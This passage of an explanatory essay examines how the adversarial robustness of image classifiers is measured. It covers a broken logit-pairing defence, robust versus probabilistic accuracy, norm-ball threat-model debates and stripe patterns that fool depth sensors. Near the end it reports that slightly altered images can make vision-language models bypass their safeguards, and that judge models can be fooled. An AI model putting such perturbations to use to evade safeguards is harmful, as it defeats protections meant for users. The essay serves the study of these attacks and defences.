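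The 27.9% came from attacks of at most ten steps. A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the models that Kannan and colleagues had released. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its chosen target class on 98.6% of images. The penalty had made the loss surface bumpier, so the attack needed more steps to find adversarial examples, but they still existed. An ordinary network also scores about zero at this budget. The released models therefore lost clean accuracy and gained nothing under attack, so they would not be worth using whatever share of inputs was attacked.

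Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues were less critical in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They found that the defence may add some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than its developers had claimed. Two variants that need less computation and train without adversarial examples only made the attacker's search harder.

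The episode shows that a weak attack can distort a deployment decision. If the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network's true accuracy under attack were 10% instead of 45.8%, its threshold would rise from 15% to 44%. A threshold calculated for any of the broken defences described earlier would also have been too low.

### What one average leaves out

Robust accuracy is an average over test images, so very different models can have the same score. A network that withstands attacks on 50% of images in every class scores the same as one that withstands 90% in half the classes and 10% in the other half. If pedestrians belong to the weaker half, the second network is much more dangerous in a car.

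The average also gives every error the same weight. Kannan and colleagues reported only targeted attacks on ImageNet so that swaps between similar dog breeds would not count as successful attacks. However, Engstrom and colleagues point out that a model that resists only targeted attacks is less robust than one that resists untargeted attacks. In malware detection, a defender worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless and may not care about the reverse.

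Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure whether the ball around it contains one adversarial example or a million. Probabilistic robustness is closer to a measure of typical behaviour. It is the probability that the model's correct answer survives a random change of a given size. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on both measures. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform and changes each pixel value by at most 0.03 (about 8/255) or 0.12. The noise columns cover only images that the network classified correctly without noise.

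| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Noise, 0.03 | Noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| Uniform noise added | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

The ordinary network fails on every image when an attacker searches the ball of allowed perturbations, but on only 2.4% of random draws from that ball. The 100% failure rate is relevant to a system with a capable opponent, and the 2.4% rate to one with a noisy sensor.

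The average failure rate hides differences between images here too. For the ordinary network, 89.8% of the correctly classified images keep their label in at least 99% of random draws. Those images account for at most 0.9 percentage points of the 2.4% average failure rate, so the other tenth must fail at least 14% of the time on average.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also provides probabilistic robustness with almost no extra effort, and cautiously suggest that separate methods for it may not be needed in practice. Their measure favours that conclusion because it excludes images that a network misclassifies before noise is added, and adversarially trained networks misclassify more of them. Multiplying this measure by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both with and without noise. The next table shows the results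 and adds a network trained on images with Gaussian noise.

| Training | Noise, 0.03 | Noise, 0.08 | Noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Gaussian noise added | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

By this measure, training on noise clearly beat PGD training at the two lower levels and equalled it at the highest. It also took about as long as ordinary training, while PGD training took ten times as long per epoch. Someone who only wants a classifier to cope with random noise has little reason to train it against attacks.

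Random pixel noise still represents only a small part of the conditions a system will meet. Gilmer and colleagues suggest a test that falls between random noise and worst-case perturbations. It collects many families of changes that preserve an image's content, leaves some families out of training, and measures accuracy on those. The model can't have adapted to the held-out families, and computing the score doesn't require solving a hard search problem. They acknowledge that such a test can still miss what a determined attacker would find.

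### A test that a secure model should pass

Gilmer and colleagues object to the security claims in papers on norm balls, but would accept the same work if it were presented as research on machine learning.

Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm ball is a very limited model of real threats. But they argue that a model that fails inside it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, although passing the test proves little. An attacker who may change an image in any way that keeps its content can make small pixel changes, so a model that fails against those changes is also vulnerable to that attacker.

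An attack is less certain to work when the attacker cannot set pixel values directly. Someone who sticks a printed pattern on a wall relies on a camera to reproduce it at an unknown distance and in unknown light. In the physical tests of *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), patches built from bold visible patterns kept working in low light, while patches optimised pixel by pixel almost stopped working.

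Searching for the worst case is also useful when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion runs. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of telling them apart. A directed search may find the rare failure, and if a strong search finds none, random events are unlikely to cause a failure either. This applies only to the kinds of change the search covers, so finding no failures inside a norm ball is not evidence that a model will work in fog.

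The third reason to study norm-bounded perturbations is scientific. A classifier can match people on ordinary photographs but do far worse than them after a change they barely notice, so it must be using different information from them. Norm balls gave researchers a precise way to study this difference, which led to the work on fragile features. This seems the strongest of the three reasons, because it doesn't depend on anyone attacking a system this way.

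In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini separated three possible aims: general robustness, robustness to the worst case, and robustness to practical attacks. He asked of one line of research, "Who even is the adversary here?", and called for more attacks and defences on practical systems. In a 2025 paper, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, likewise called for researchers to state in each paper whether they are aiming for real security or scientific understanding.

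Rando and colleagues argue that even the "toy" problem remains largely unsolved, and that researchers have little hope with vaguer problems if they can't solve one with a precise definition and an automatic score. The first claim still fits the evidence, since the best CIFAR-10 networks fail on a quarter of test images at the usual perturbation budget. The second is reasonable but not certain, because a practical system can add defences outside the classifier that the standard test excludes, such as a limit on queries or a second sensor.

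### Stripes that mislead depth sensors

A case from 2026 supports Gilmer and colleagues on the kind of change that matters. Many robots and some vehicles judge distance with two cameras side by side. Software looks for the same point in both images and measures how far it has moved between them. The larger this shift, the closer the object:

distance = focal length × distance between the cameras / shift.

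With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 m apart, an object 10 m away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match equally well, which would put the object at 15 m or 7.5 m.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system in the car behind underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.

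The repeated pattern is visible, and its norm doesn't affect whether it works. Rampazzi points out that an ordinary fence can have the same effect, so no attacker is needed. The weakness still fits Goodfellow's description of a dangerous error, because it is easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Training on small pixel changes would not obviously help, because the ambiguity lies in the matching problem itself. The University of Florida team instead changed the software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

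A simple repeated pattern does not always fool the model. When *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a patch with such a pattern 7 m away, the model estimated the distance as 7.1 m. An attacker may therefore have to design the pattern carefully. The tests on a real vehicle took place at a controlled facility, not in traffic.

### Small changes and vision-language models

Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, reports that small pixel changes of the kind norm balls describe can make some models that take both images and text give answers they would normally withhold. This supports the view that vulnerability to norm-bounded perturbations carries over to systems people use.

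It is less clear that the case supplies the example Gilmer and colleagues could not find. A user who sends an altered image to a model has nobody to hide the alteration from, so a conspicuous alteration would work just as well. Invisibility would matter if a person checked the image first, and even then the image would usually only need to look unsuspicious.

Robust accuracy also has no direct counterpart for such models. A program can check a classifier's answer against a label, but deciding whether a written answer is harmful requires judgement. Rando and colleagues note that the language models often used to make this judgement can also be fooled.
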